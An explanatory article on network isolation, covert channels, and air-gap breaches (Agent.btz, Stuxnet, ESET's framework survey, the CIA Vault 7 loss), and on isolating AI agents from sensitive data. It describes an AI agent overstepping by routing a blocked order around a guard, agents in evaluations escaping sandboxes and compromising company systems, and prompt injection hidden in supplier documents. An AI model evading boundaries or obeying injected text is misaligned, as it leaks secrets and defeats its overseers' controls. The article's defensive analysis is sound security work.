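# Network segregation for isolating AI agents from sensitive data

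## Isolated networks and AI agents: the basic ideas

Network segregation means keeping computer systems on separate networks and controlling or forbidding the movement of data between them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it mainly to protect secrets, while operators of power plants and other industrial systems use it mainly to prevent outside interference. Both kinds of isolated network still need software updates and outside information, and people outside usually want their results. Each exchange opens a path across the boundary, and much of the field concerns what such a path can carry.

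An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and acts through tools such as file access, code execution and web requests. Hospitals, software firms and defence ministries have reasons to let agents work on sensitive data, but many of the tasks also require something from outside the network, such as a web search or a software package. The established vocabulary of network isolation comes from work on human users and fixed programs, but most of it also applies to agents.

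### Ways to join two networks

A security domain is a network or group of systems under one security policy. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) adds that a single organisation owns or controls it. A network classified Secret and a plant control network are both security domains. The internet also counts as one, with no defined policy and unbounded risk. Where two domains meet, the more sensitive or trusted one is called the high side and the other is called the low side.

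The boundary can protect confidentiality, which means keeping data from people not entitled to it, and integrity, which means preventing unauthorised changes to data and systems. A defence network usually needs both. A power plant may need mainly integrity, because its temperature readings may be of no use to a spy, but an outsider who could change a valve setting would be a serious danger.

A hypothetical naval supply office has two networks. The high side holds Secret sailing schedules. The low side connects to the internet and carries orders to civilian food suppliers. Staff on the high side need to get price lists and port weather from outside and send orders out.

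An air gap means the two domains have no network connection, so data moves between them only when someone carries it. For example, a clerk copies the price list to a disc and loads it on the high side. The isolation is strong as long as nobody carries anything across, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that passing removable media between systems in effect bridges the gap, and that routine maintenance and patching bring the same risk.

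A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in one direction and has no physical path for the other. A diode pointing inward can continuously deliver weather reports and price lists to the high side but can't carry orders out, while one pointing outward does the reverse. Many ordinary network protocols need replies, so a diode alone would break them. The glossary entry for *unidirectional gateway* from NIST, the US standards institute, therefore covers both the one-way hardware and the software around it, which replicates databases and emulates the servers that each side needs to communicate with. A diode restricts only the direction of data, so a malicious file can travel inward through it as easily as a weather report.

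A guard is a device that inspects each item crossing between domains and passes only what a written policy allows. In the supply office it might accept an order that consists of a supplier code, a product code, a quantity and a delivery date, and reject everything else.

A cross-domain solution is the whole assured system that connects two security domains, often combining diodes, guards and procedures. The supply office might install one diode for each direction, put a different filter on each path, log every transfer and require an officer to approve each order. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), a chapter of the Australian government's security manual, requires such a system wherever a Secret or Top Secret network connects to another domain, with isolated upward and downward paths and independent security functions on each. *Cross domain approach and architecture*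 (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats cross domain as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in an organisation's data flows, and warns buyers against thinking of it as a single appliance that eliminates risk.

Egress is data leaving a domain, or the path by which it leaves. Release, also called declassification, is a deliberate, authorised decision to let information pass to a less sensitive domain. The supply office cannot avoid release, because a supplier delivering two tonnes of food has to know the port and the date, and these reveal something about where a ship will be.

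### Two rules for the flow of data

Computer scientists working for the US Air Force turned these concerns into formal rules in the 1970s. Suppose that every file and every running program carries a label from an ordered list, such as Unclassified < Confidential < Secret < Top Secret. The confidentiality rule is then a single comparison:

data may flow from A to B only if label(A) ≤ label(B).

The Bell–LaPadula model prevents data from moving to a lower label. A program can read a file only if the program's label is at least as high as the file's (no reading up), because reading moves data from the file to the program. It can write to a file only if the file's label is at least as high as its own (no writing down), because writing moves data from the program to the file. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) laid the model's mathematical groundwork, and the ban on writing down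 came later.

The reason for the ban on writing down is less obvious than the reason for the ban on reading up. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) explains it with an example. Tom lets Dick read a private file and wants to keep it from Harry. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly makes a copy that Harry can open. An access list on the original file does not protect the copy, but labels do. If the file is Secret and Harry has no Secret clearance, the editor must run at Secret to read the file, so it can write its copy only at Secret or above, where Harry cannot read it.

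According to Sandhu, the ban on writing to a lower classification level applies to programs and not to people. A person with a Secret clearance may write an Unclassified document because the organisation trusts that person to leave the secrets out. It does not trust a program to do this, because the program may contain hidden code. Organisations would like to trust AI agents, which are programs, to use the same discretion as a cleared employee, but the security model has no category for such a program.

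Confidentiality labels do not protect against tampering. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the report that introduced the Biba model, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs need to read it, so it should carry a low label. Military logistics in a national emergency depend on its being right, so almost nobody should be able to alter it, and that calls for a high one. One label cannot do both jobs. Biba's answer was a separate integrity label with the comparison reversed:

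data may flow from A to B only if integrity(A) ≥ integrity(B).

A trusted program may not read less trusted data ("no read down"), and a less trusted program may not write to trusted files ("no write up").

The two rules conflict when both apply to a single link. For example, a link might connect two levels, high and low, where the high side is both more secret and more trusted.

| Direction of flow | Confidentiality rule (Bell–LaPadula) | Integrity rule (Biba) |
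|---|---|---|
| Low side to high side | allowed | forbidden |
| High side to low side | forbidden | allowed |

Sending the weather report up reveals no secrets, but it brings data of unknown quality into a trusted network. Sending the sailing schedule down would leak a secret, though it would corrupt nothing. Each transfer breaks either the secrecy rule or the integrity rule, so enforcing both blocks all traffic between the networks. Sandhu points out that if one label serves both purposes, each program can read and write only at its own level. The result is an air gap created by policy. Because each direction breaks a different rule, two organisations can both install diodes but point them in opposite directions. An intelligence agency that fears leaks will let data in but not out, and a plant operator that fears interference will do the reverse.

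Using separate labels for confidentiality and integrity partly resolves the deadlock. Data may flow from A to B only if B is at least as secret as A and A is at least as trustworthy as B. A public but carefully maintained navigation chart may therefore enter the Secret network, but a page from the open web may not unless the network has a separate area for untrusted material.

Under the same rules, a program that reads both secret files and open web pages needs a high confidentiality label for the files and a low integrity label for the web pages. It may then read everything in the system, but it may write only to places that are equally secret and equally untrusted. It therefore cannot send anything to the low side or change anything that people rely on. Many of the tasks people want agents to do put them in this position.

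In its report, MITRE considered a less strict policy that lets a program read less trusted data but lowers the program's integrity level to match. MITRE found this workable in principle but "rather disagreeable" in practice, because a program can lose the right to modify files it needs and cannot recover without restarting. Some current agent designs face a similar choice. They use information-flow control, which labels data by sensitivity and trust and blocks any action that would send data where its label forbids. These designs apply the labels to material inside the agent's own run.

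Real organisations still need to send some information from high to low, which the lattice of labels does not allow. In the usual arrangement Sandhu describes, information may go from high to a sanitising process and from there to low, but never directly from high to low. He notes that system builders treat this as an exception outside the normal framework. A guard performs this exceptional function. The flow rules can therefore establish that the supply office's orders must pass through a guard, but they do not determine which orders the guard should let through.

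### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) looked at the program rather than the network and asked how to let it use private data without leaking it. In his version, a customer gives data to a service, which is a program written by someone else, and wants the results back without anything reaching the service's owner. Lampson thought leaks were worse than bad work in one respect, because a wrong answer gives the customer evidence for a complaint, while a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened.

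Lampson's first rule is certainly sufficient to confine a program. The program keeps no memory between calls and calls no other program. He judged such total isolation "quite impractical", since it forbids even innocuous requests to the operating system, which can carry information out. He replaced it with a rule of transitivity, under which anything the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. Modern systems often break this rule by allowing transitive access, in which a program reaches a forbidden destination through a permitted service. For example, a program with no internet access may be able to use an internal server that has it. The Australian Signals Directorate raises the same concern about whole networks, where data that spills into one domain may travel further through a connection that nobody considered.

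Lampson then described three types of path through which a program can leak information: storage that another program can read, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels. A covert channel is a path that carries information although it was not designed to. His example was the load that a program places on the computer, which a second program can observe. Such a channel is noisy, but coding techniques can make it reliable, however small the effect, if a low data rate is acceptable.

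The owner must receive a bill, even though the amounts on it can encode other information. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the bill's format would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The same applies to the supply office's order form. A quantity field that accepts any number from 1 to 1,000 can carry about ten bits per order, while a 400-character free-text note can carry more than 2,000 bits. A tight format therefore protects a large file quite well, since moving it out would take an enormous number of orders, but it protects a small secret badly. Nine bits are enough to identify any date in a year, and a sailing date may be what the office wants to hide.

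Covert channels have proved hard to close entirely without slowing the system. Lampson suggested that the operating system could disguise a program's effects, for instance by slowing it down, or just limit the channel's capacity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Sandhu put the capacity of neglected channels at up to several million bits per second. Similarly, according to the Australian guidance, there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data among valid data when complex data types cross a network boundary, and a cross-domain solution can only reduce the bandwidth available. A designer can choose a limit and decide whether the secrets on the high side would still be safe enough if data leaked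 at that rate.

### What an agent changes

Lampson's service was a fixed piece of code. An agent differs from it in several ways that affect the boundary. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act for users "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". For example, a user might ask an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a file. The agent searches the mail, opens messages, and writes and saves the summary, choosing each step based on the previous one.

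An agent's sequence of actions isn't written in advance, which disrupts the normal way of granting permissions. A phone app's developer declares what the app needs, and an analyst can compare that declaration with the code. An agent is given only a task, so there is no such declaration to check. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes. They consider it an open research problem to infer each policy from ordinary language when untrusted text is already in the agent's context.

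Agents may also follow instructions they find in the material they read. Prompt injection is text in that material that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Deciding when an agent is wrong to follow such text is the main difficulty. An agent that reads a tool's documentation should do what the documentation recommends, and an agent that finds a reference to a related issue may be right to look it up. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful adjustment from injection by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents are poor at establishing where an instruction came from. Traffic coming in across a boundary, such as a supplier's product description, can therefore change what an agent does next, even if it would be harmless data to an ordinary program.

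Training models to ignore such text helps but doesn't guarantee that they will, because models are probabilistic and can respond differently to the same prompt. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, which an attacker could still get past by trying repeatedly.

The data an agent sends out is also harder to check. Guards work best on fixed formats, but agents write large amounts of prose and code. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that confidence in any filter falls as the data grows more complex. It also says that human reviewers are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the material becomes longer or more frequent.

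The last difference is that an agent with a goal can look for another route when a boundary blocks it, whereas an ordinary program that meets a closed port reports an error or stops. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations used shared infrastructure to get past their isolation, and they compromised systems at both companies. The models' own safeguards had been reduced, so the incident is poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. It does show that agents can do this, and that designs which assume a confined program will stay passive are out of date.

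The paper concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it, much as an operating system prepares for hostile requests from any program it runs. Sandhu's account leaves open whether an agent should be treated like a program or like a cleared employee, and the paper treats it like a program. An agent without an employee's discretion cannot decide what is safe to release, so someone or something else has to, and checking the agent's output may take up the time saved by using it. The paper accepts that better-behaved models reduce the burden on the surrounding defences, and objects only to relying on good behaviour alone.

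### Three threats

Sensitive data can end up on the low side for quite different reasons. For example, the supply office might have an agent prepare food orders from the sailing schedule.

An outsider may steer the agent through text that it reads. For example, a supplier's price list might contain a line that the agent takes as an instruction to add the ship's full itinerary to the order, and the agent does so. The agent acts as a deceived insider would, and whoever wrote the line is the one with hostile intent.

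The agent may overstep while pursuing its task, with no outsider involved. For example, the guard might reject an order because of a faulty product code. The agent, still trying to get the food delivered, then finds an internal service that can reach the internet and sends the order through it.

An agent may also disclose sensitive information by mistake, even if nobody has manipulated it and it hasn't bypassed any controls. For example, it might write "needed before departure on the 14th" in a notes field because a human clerk would find that helpful.

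*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly distinguishes external manipulation, misaligned objectives and model errors, and holds that a boundary should stop a forbidden action whatever its cause. This is a sound requirement for a boundary but less useful for choosing one, because each design deals with some causes better than others. An outward diode would keep the supplier's text from reaching the agent, but it would not address the departure date in the notes field. Removing the notes field deals with the date and limits what a manipulated agent could send through the guard, but it does not stop an agent that has found a route around the guard. Closing that route requires tracing every service the agent can reach and every place those services can reach in turn.

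The causes also leave different evidence. When an agent has been steered, the text that steered it is somewhere in the material it read. Overstepping tends to leave a run of blocked attempts, which an operator can watch for. A mistake may leave neither. For example, if the agent sends a correctly formatted order for a ship whose voyage the navy has not yet announced, the guard will pass it because the order breaks no written rule.

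## Air gaps crossed on removable media: Agent.btz, Stuxnet and later cases

In the best-known failures of air gaps, malicious software crossed on USB flash drives that people carried between networks. The US military found such software in its classified networks in 2008. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, probably entered an Iranian nuclear plant in a similar way. Security companies have since documented more than a dozen other tools built to cross air gaps, the latest in 2026.

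### Agent.btz in US military networks

In 2008 the US military kept its classified networks separate from the public internet. They included SIPRNet, which carries classified material for the Defense and State departments, and JWICS, which carries top-secret information. That October, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a program inside a classified network trying to send signals to a computer outside. The program, which a Finnish security firm had named Agent.btz, had infected both SIPRNet and JWICS. Nakashima (2011) reconstructed the episode in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* from interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew about it.

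William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave the official account two years later in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, and that the breach began when the drive was inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. A Pentagon news report, *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict* (2010), adds that someone had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Lynn said officials had not previously thought their classified networks could be penetrated.

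Moving data upward like this breaks an integrity rule such as Biba's, but no secrecy rule. Nakashima reports that officials had long worried about people taking classified material out of these networks, but this time malware had got in. A flash drive is also a poor tool for one-way delivery because computers can write to it, so a drive that a soldier used to bring a file in could later carry data out.

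It is less clear whether any data got out. Lynn wrote only that data "could be transferred" to foreign servers. Officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged that Agent.btz had reached a controlling computer or put secret documents in enemy hands. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) quotes an officer from the clean-up who said that nobody knew how much information the program had taken or whether that information had left the networks. Shachtman also notes that SIPRNet and JWICS had only minimal connections to the public internet, which would have made it hard for an outsider to use the program. Because they had some connection, these networks may not have had an air gap in the strict sense. Although the program got in, the separation may well have prevented secret data from leaving. The program was detected because it tried to contact its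 controllers.

The program's origin is disputed too. US officials suspected Russia's intelligence service, and Russia called the allegation groundless. Some people who worked on the clean-up doubted that a spy agency was responsible. Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security firm Symantec had rated as a very low risk, and it had circulated on civilian computers for months, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon computer networks attacked* (2008). When Shachtman asked why a spy service would use something so weak, Lynn agreed that it was not the most capable threat and said that this "kind of makes the point". If the doubters are right, the case is even more worrying for anyone who relies on an air gap, because a common worm would have reached two classified networks by accident.

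The military called its response Operation Buckshot Yankee. NSA staff quickly found a way to make the program shut itself down and tested it the day after briefing the government's leaders. Removing the program took much longer, because technicians had to take individual computers offline, clean them and reformat their disks. New infections tailed off in early 2009, and Shachtman puts the whole effort at nearly 14 months. Investigators collected thousands of thumb drives, many of them infected, but never identified the first infected one. Nakashima's sources thought someone in Afghanistan, where most infections occurred, had probably used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. This doesn't quite match Lynn's account, which mentions a base in the Middle East.

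The lack of an inventory slowed the work. By Lynn's count the US military had 15,000 networks and seven million computing devices. General Kevin Chilton, who headed US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how they were configured, and still had no answer after more than a month. People who believe that nothing can get into an air-gapped network have less reason to keep track of what is on it, although the air gap itself does not cause the neglect.

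In November 2008 the Defense Department banned thumb drives worldwide. Officers in the field objected because many of them relied on the drives to download combat imagery and share after-action reports. The department partly lifted the ban in February 2010, after putting other protections in place. It also sped up the rollout of software that monitors individual computers for threats, and made security training and updates mandatory. Officials were already considering a single command for military networks, and the episode strengthened the case for US Cyber Command, which began operations in May 2010.

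Lynn's article describes two other defences, one that scans traffic where military networks meet the open internet and one that searches for intruders already inside. A scanner at the internet boundary can't detect a flash drive that someone carries in, so only the second defence would have helped much once Agent.btz had reached a classified machine.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

The plant at Natanz enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of fast, fragile centrifuges. Small industrial computers called controllers operate the valves and motors that keep pressure and speed within safe limits. Stuxnet was malicious software that changed what such controllers did. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes three layers of the attack. The software spread through ordinary computers, manipulated the controllers, and used them to damage the machinery. Its two main routines attacked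 the same centrifuge rotors, one through gas pressure and the other through speed.

Stuxnet was an attack on integrity. It used false commands that could break centrifuges at Natanz, and it corrupted the information that might have warned the staff. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), an early version, apparently active by late 2007, took over the monitoring system so that operators would not notice the attack. A network built only to keep secrets in would have offered little protection against this.

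Espionage played a part in preparing the Stuxnet attack. Stuxnet collected engineering project files from the computers it infected, and its makers also seem to have known a lot about the target plant. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) observes that if Natanz was the target, the makers used information that even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly visited the plant, did not have.

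#### The contractors

As far as is known, Stuxnet spread towards the plant through companies that were probably its suppliers. Each copy logged the computers it had passed through, so researchers could trace its spread back. Symantec had traced the 2009 and 2010 versions to five organisations without naming them. The security company Kaspersky then analysed more than 2,000 files and identified the five in *Stuxnet: Zero victims* (2014). Four were Iranian industrial automation firms. Kaspersky believed that one of them, Foolad Technic, must have held plans for many of Iran's largest industrial enterprises. The attackers infected the same computer there in both years. Kaspersky was less sure about the fifth, but thought it was most probably Kala Electric, the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges.

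The first of these infections happened only hours after the makers had finished that version of the malware. Kaspersky considers this too short a time for anyone to have delivered a USB drive, so the attackers probably reached the first company some other way. A removable drive could still have carried the malware from a contractor into the isolated plant. A contractor has an office network with email and internet access, and a legitimate reason to bring files and equipment to the plant. An attacker who gets into the office network can then wait for the contractor to carry the malware across the gap during normal work.

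Kaspersky says this approach was "probably successful". The logs record Stuxnet starting at the contractors and spreading outward, but not its arrival at Natanz. It spread from Behpajooh, an automation firm, to another network, most likely that of Iran's largest steel maker, and then to thousands of other systems. By July 2010 it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. Albright and colleagues attribute this spread partly to Stuxnet's design, because infecting more systems raised the chance that an infected drive would eventually reach an industrial control system. The air gap made the attack harder, and the effort to cross it led to infections at organizations that were not targets.

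#### How isolated was the plant?

Albright and colleagues state that the Natanz control systems had no internet connection, and infer that Stuxnet must have arrived on a removable drive, perhaps carried by staff who did not know their computers were infected. Kaspersky uses the more cautious phrase "no direct internet connections". Its analysts were not certain that the centrifuges were at Natanz, and raised the possibility of a second Iranian site, Fordow.

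A plant with no internet connection can still have links to an office network or a contractor's laptop, and under the strict definition it would then have no air gap. Outsiders have little evidence about whether Natanz had such links. Iran has never confirmed that Stuxnet attacked the plant, and by 2010 it had not let the IAEA examine the control equipment closely enough to identify the controllers. The popular description of Stuxnet as software that jumped an air gap is therefore plausible but rests on inference.

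The lesson for plant operators depends on whether Natanz had a complete air gap. If it did, removable drives carried the malware across it, and the obvious response is stricter control of drives. If contractors could connect their own machines, the plant's real boundary included the contractors' offices, and controls on drives would have covered only part of it. Langner is sceptical of the usual lessons in either case, and regards the new emphasis on air gaps, antivirus software and security updates as a sign that people had not understood how the attack worked.

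#### The damage

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues compared successive IAEA inspection reports and concluded that Iran had removed and replaced roughly that number in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, at up to 10% a year according to officials close to the IAEA. At that rate, a plant of this size would lose a little over 200 in three months, so 1,000 in a short period was well outside the normal range.

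Other explanations remained possible. The worst-affected section of the plant might have had badly made parts, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment that Stuxnet looked for. Enriched uranium output rose during the same period, although it stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that vigilance had prevented any harm.

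In a 2011 report, the Institute for Science and International Security dropped most of its earlier caution and wrote that the malware had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges and led Iran to turn off many more. In 2013, Langner still considered the outcome unclear because nobody outside knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported that the institute's analysts found the attack had helped slow the programme but had not stopped Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium.

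### Seventeen frameworks and two later campaigns

Agent.btz and Stuxnet are famous cases and may not be typical. To find a more general pattern, the Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared every known framework, or set of malicious tools, built to work across an air gap. It counted only frameworks that provided a hidden offline channel between an isolated system and the attacker, whether the channel carried commands in and data out or only data out. ESET found 17, using material published by more than ten organisations and some analysis of its own.

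All 17 frameworks attacked Windows systems and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. All performed some form of espionage, including Stuxnet, which gathered engineering files. ESET found no case where a framework used covert physical signalling, nor any reason to suspect that one had.

ESET distinguishes between "connected" and "offline" frameworks. Most are connected. The attacker first compromises a computer with internet access, then relies on an unwitting employee to move a drive between that computer and the isolated one. The rarer offline frameworks involve no internet-connected computer and seem to depend on a collaborator on site who deliberately handles the drive. About half of all the frameworks could only send information out. An attacker using one of these has to decide in advance what the software should look for and can't correct it afterwards.

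The definition does not mention USB drives, so it did not guarantee the result. However, the sample contains only tools that somebody discovered and described. Security companies usually find new threats through reports that their products send back over the internet, and isolated computers send none, which ESET calls a significant blind spot. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* dates the oldest known framework to 2005 or earlier, but nobody described it in public until 2014. Three of the 17 appear only in leaked documents, and ESET had no samples of them. Attacks on other operating systems would probably also be harder to find if most of the people looking work on Windows.

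Researchers have shown in the laboratory that data can escape from an isolated computer through physical emissions, but ESET knew of no publicly disclosed attack that had used such a method. Some attacks had been alleged, but no peer-reviewed public analysis supported the claims. Such attacks might leave fewer traces than a flash drive, so the lack of confirmed cases doesn't prove that they never happen, but it is a good reason to deal with drives first, as ESET advises.

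Two later campaigns fit the same pattern. ESET's 2024 report on GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats, describes attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019 and on a national government body in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. The group used a different toolset in each, and ESET considers it quite unusual for one group to build two such toolsets in five years. In the embassy attack, a removable drive carried information about the isolated computer out to a connected one, and later carried new programs back in. ESET never established how the group first got into either organisation. It also had to infer part of the chain in the embassy attack, including the component that copied files from the isolated computer to the drive.

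The other campaign is Ruby Jumper, which the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) attributes it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. Its tools also use removable media to pass commands and data in both directions between connected and isolated computers, and one component's only function is to spread the infection to more machines through the same media. Park does not identify any organisation whose isolated network the group had entered. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a state-backed group still thinks it worthwhile to develop tools that use removable media, but weaker evidence about how often the approach succeeds.

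Despite these tools, air gaps seem to keep out most attackers, though perhaps not a stray worm like Agent.btz. ESET points out that breaching an isolated network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one, and that only well-organised groups, usually with state support, have built frameworks for it. The 17 known frameworks from about 15 years are a tiny number compared with the amount of malware on the open internet. However, organisations that install air gaps are often the ones that attackers capable of crossing them most want to reach.

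### The carrier as the connection

When people carry updates and files to an isolated network by hand, the drive or laptop they use links it to other networks. Messages have to wait for the next trip, but each trip can move a lot of data. A 64-gigabyte drive carried across once a day can carry an average of nearly six million bits per second, which is comparable to a modest internet connection. The low-bandwidth covert channels that worried Lampson matter much less when a link of this size is in daily use.

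The link is also hard to see. A network diagram of SIPRNet would not have shown the thumb drives, and a diagram of an Iranian plant would probably not have included its automation contractors' offices. Most of the people who made these connections were doing their jobs. The officers who complained about the Pentagon's ban had been using drives to share imagery that other soldiers needed, and had no equally convenient alternative.

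An authorised user can also take files across an air gap without malware, which is how the CIA lost the contents of an isolated development network. Controls that look for malware will not detect someone copying ordinary documents.

### Recommended defences

ESET recommends several measures against the methods that known frameworks have used. Organisations should keep email off the connected computers, or run it in a separate isolated environment, because many attacks begin with email. They should remove or disable USB ports on the isolated network, except on the few machines that need them. They should also sanitise every drive before it goes into an isolated computer, prevent programs from running directly off removable media, and regularly inspect the isolated systems for signs of intrusion. SecurityWeek's summary of the research adds that these systems need to be kept up to date. ESET's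 lead researcher warns that an air gap "is not a silver bullet" and does not make up for old software or bad habits.

Removing every port would be the most complete protection, but ESET accepts that not every organisation can do it. The Pentagon's ban on removable media helped stop the infection, but it also interrupted work that people considered essential, and the department eventually relaxed it. Limiting transfers to a few machines protects less completely but is more practical. It also gives the organisation a place to check what comes in and a record of who brought it. Investigators had no such record when they searched thousands of drives for the source of Agent.btz.

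Updating an isolated system is awkward because it means bringing in new software and running it. A rule that blocks programs on removable drives therefore needs an exception for approved updates, and someone has to decide which suppliers to trust. Stuxnet's makers seem to have chosen their first victims because those companies were trusted suppliers. Checking that an update came from a known supplier is worthwhile, but it doesn't protect the system if an attacker has already compromised that supplier.

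Langner's criticism also applies here. The measures on ESET's list make it harder for malicious software to get in or send data out, but they do little to limit what a compromised controller can do to a centrifuge. Stopping the software at the gap or on its way out may be enough for a network that protects secrets. A plant's operators also have to consider the damage that a single successful crossing could do, even if the software never sends anything back to the attacker. Regular inspection helps less if the inspectors rely on the plant's own displays, because malicious software can falsify them, as Stuxnet did.

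### What an isolated AI system brings in

None of these cases involved an AI agent, but an agent on an isolated network also needs data carried in from outside. If the hypothetical naval supply office runs a language model on its own high-side servers, with no outside connection, it will still have to import new versions of the model, software packages for the agent to use, and documents for it to read.

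A model update is a very large file of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Staff can check that the file is the one the supplier sent, but they can't read it to find out what the model will do, as they might with a short program. They have to test the model or rely on the supplier. Like the automation contractors in Iran, the supplier works outside the air gap and provides products that are used inside it, so an attacker may find it easier to compromise the supplier first.

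Software packages come in larger numbers and from more sources. An agent that writes code may need hundreds of them, many written by volunteers, and each may depend on others. The office could import a fixed collection on a drive and refresh it every few months, but the agent would sometimes lack a package or work with an outdated one. An internal service like the one in OpenAI's research sandbox could instead fetch packages on request, replacing occasional transfers by drive with a permanent connection.

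Documents are the least suspicious carriers of malicious content, and they may be the hardest to control when an agent reads them. In the older cases, the malicious content had to run as a program, which is why ESET recommends blocking programs on removable drives. A prompt injection in a supplier's price list is ordinary English text. It would pass a virus scan and remain on the drive after cleaning, and the agent might act on it without anyone breaking the rule against running software from a drive. The office can reduce the danger by limiting what the agent may do after reading material from outside.

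An injected instruction on an isolated network has the same limitation as the simpler frameworks in ESET's survey, because the attacker has to write it in advance and can't see how the agent responds. The attacker gets something back only if it leaves the network, for example in an order or report that the agent has written. A drive that brings price lists in and takes orders out can carry both the instruction and the response. The office could instead keep the incoming and outgoing paths separate, as the Australian security manual requires of cross-domain solutions, by using different media for each direction and never returning an outgoing drive to the isolated network. Someone would still have to check the outgoing files for anything the agent should have left out.

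## The CIA's isolated development network and the loss of its files

In spring 2016, someone copied a large store of hacking tools and documents from a closed CIA network and gave it to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked government material. WikiLeaks began posting the files on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7. A jury found that Joshua Schulte, a programmer who worked on the network and had helped to run it, was responsible. Agent.btz and Stuxnet, by contrast, came from outside the networks they infected.

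The main public account of the loss is the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report*, an internal review that the task force sent to the agency's leaders in October 2017. According to the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, it came out in 2020, after part of it was used as evidence in court and the senator obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department. The heavy redactions hide even the number of tools lost.

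### A network inside a vault

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence wrote its hacking tools on a network called DevLAN, short for development local area network. The tools collected information from the computers of foreign governments and terrorist groups. They depended on secrecy because a target that recognised a tool could block it and perhaps trace the operation to the CIA officer behind it.

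Richard Evanchec, one of the FBI's lead agents on the case, described the building at Schulte's trial in 2022. According to the Southern District Reporters transcript, employees passed armed police at a gate, then a turnstile that required a badge and a PIN. Each office was a vault with its own badge reader, a steel door, an alarm and a combination lock. Staff generally held Top Secret clearances, but could enter a vault only if their work required it. Evanchec testified that people could access DevLAN "only within CIA spaces."

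This description fits an air gap, but DevLAN may still have had links to other CIA systems. The task force refers more loosely to "mission systems", which individual units ran themselves, and notes that some had no connection to the agency's main office network. The arrangement was well suited to keeping out a foreign hacker or a burglar, but it offered less protection against the people who worked on DevLAN, because they had already passed the guards, locks and background checks.

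### What the task force found

The CIA task force estimated that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. It couldn't narrow the range because DevLAN had no user activity monitoring and no robust server auditing.

The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force called everyday security "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable media. Access to most of the sensitive tools was not limited to the people working on them. Old data also stayed available to users indefinitely, so a thief could take years of work at once. The unit had reason to know the risks of thumb drives, since Schulte had largely written Brutal Kangaroo, a set of tools for infecting them that is described in one of the leaked manuals.

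DevLAN nevertheless met all the agency's requirements at the time and had passed its security certification. The CIA required less of mission systems than of its main office network, which already had activity monitoring. Units had argued that running their own systems gave them the speed and functions they needed, and no single officer was responsible for the security of all these systems. Reviews of privileged users also focused on the office network and left out DevLAN's developers. DevLAN therefore had weaker internal controls than the office network, even though it was more isolated. Trust in the isolation may have contributed to this, but the task force mainly blamed pressure to produce new tools and a culture that put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. Wyden said it was a mistake for the law to exempt intelligence agencies from federal cybersecurity requirements.

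The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published the files, about a year later. The task force wrote that the agency "might still be unaware of the loss" if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, and thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems. Lampson had warned in 1973 that leaks generally leave no sign.

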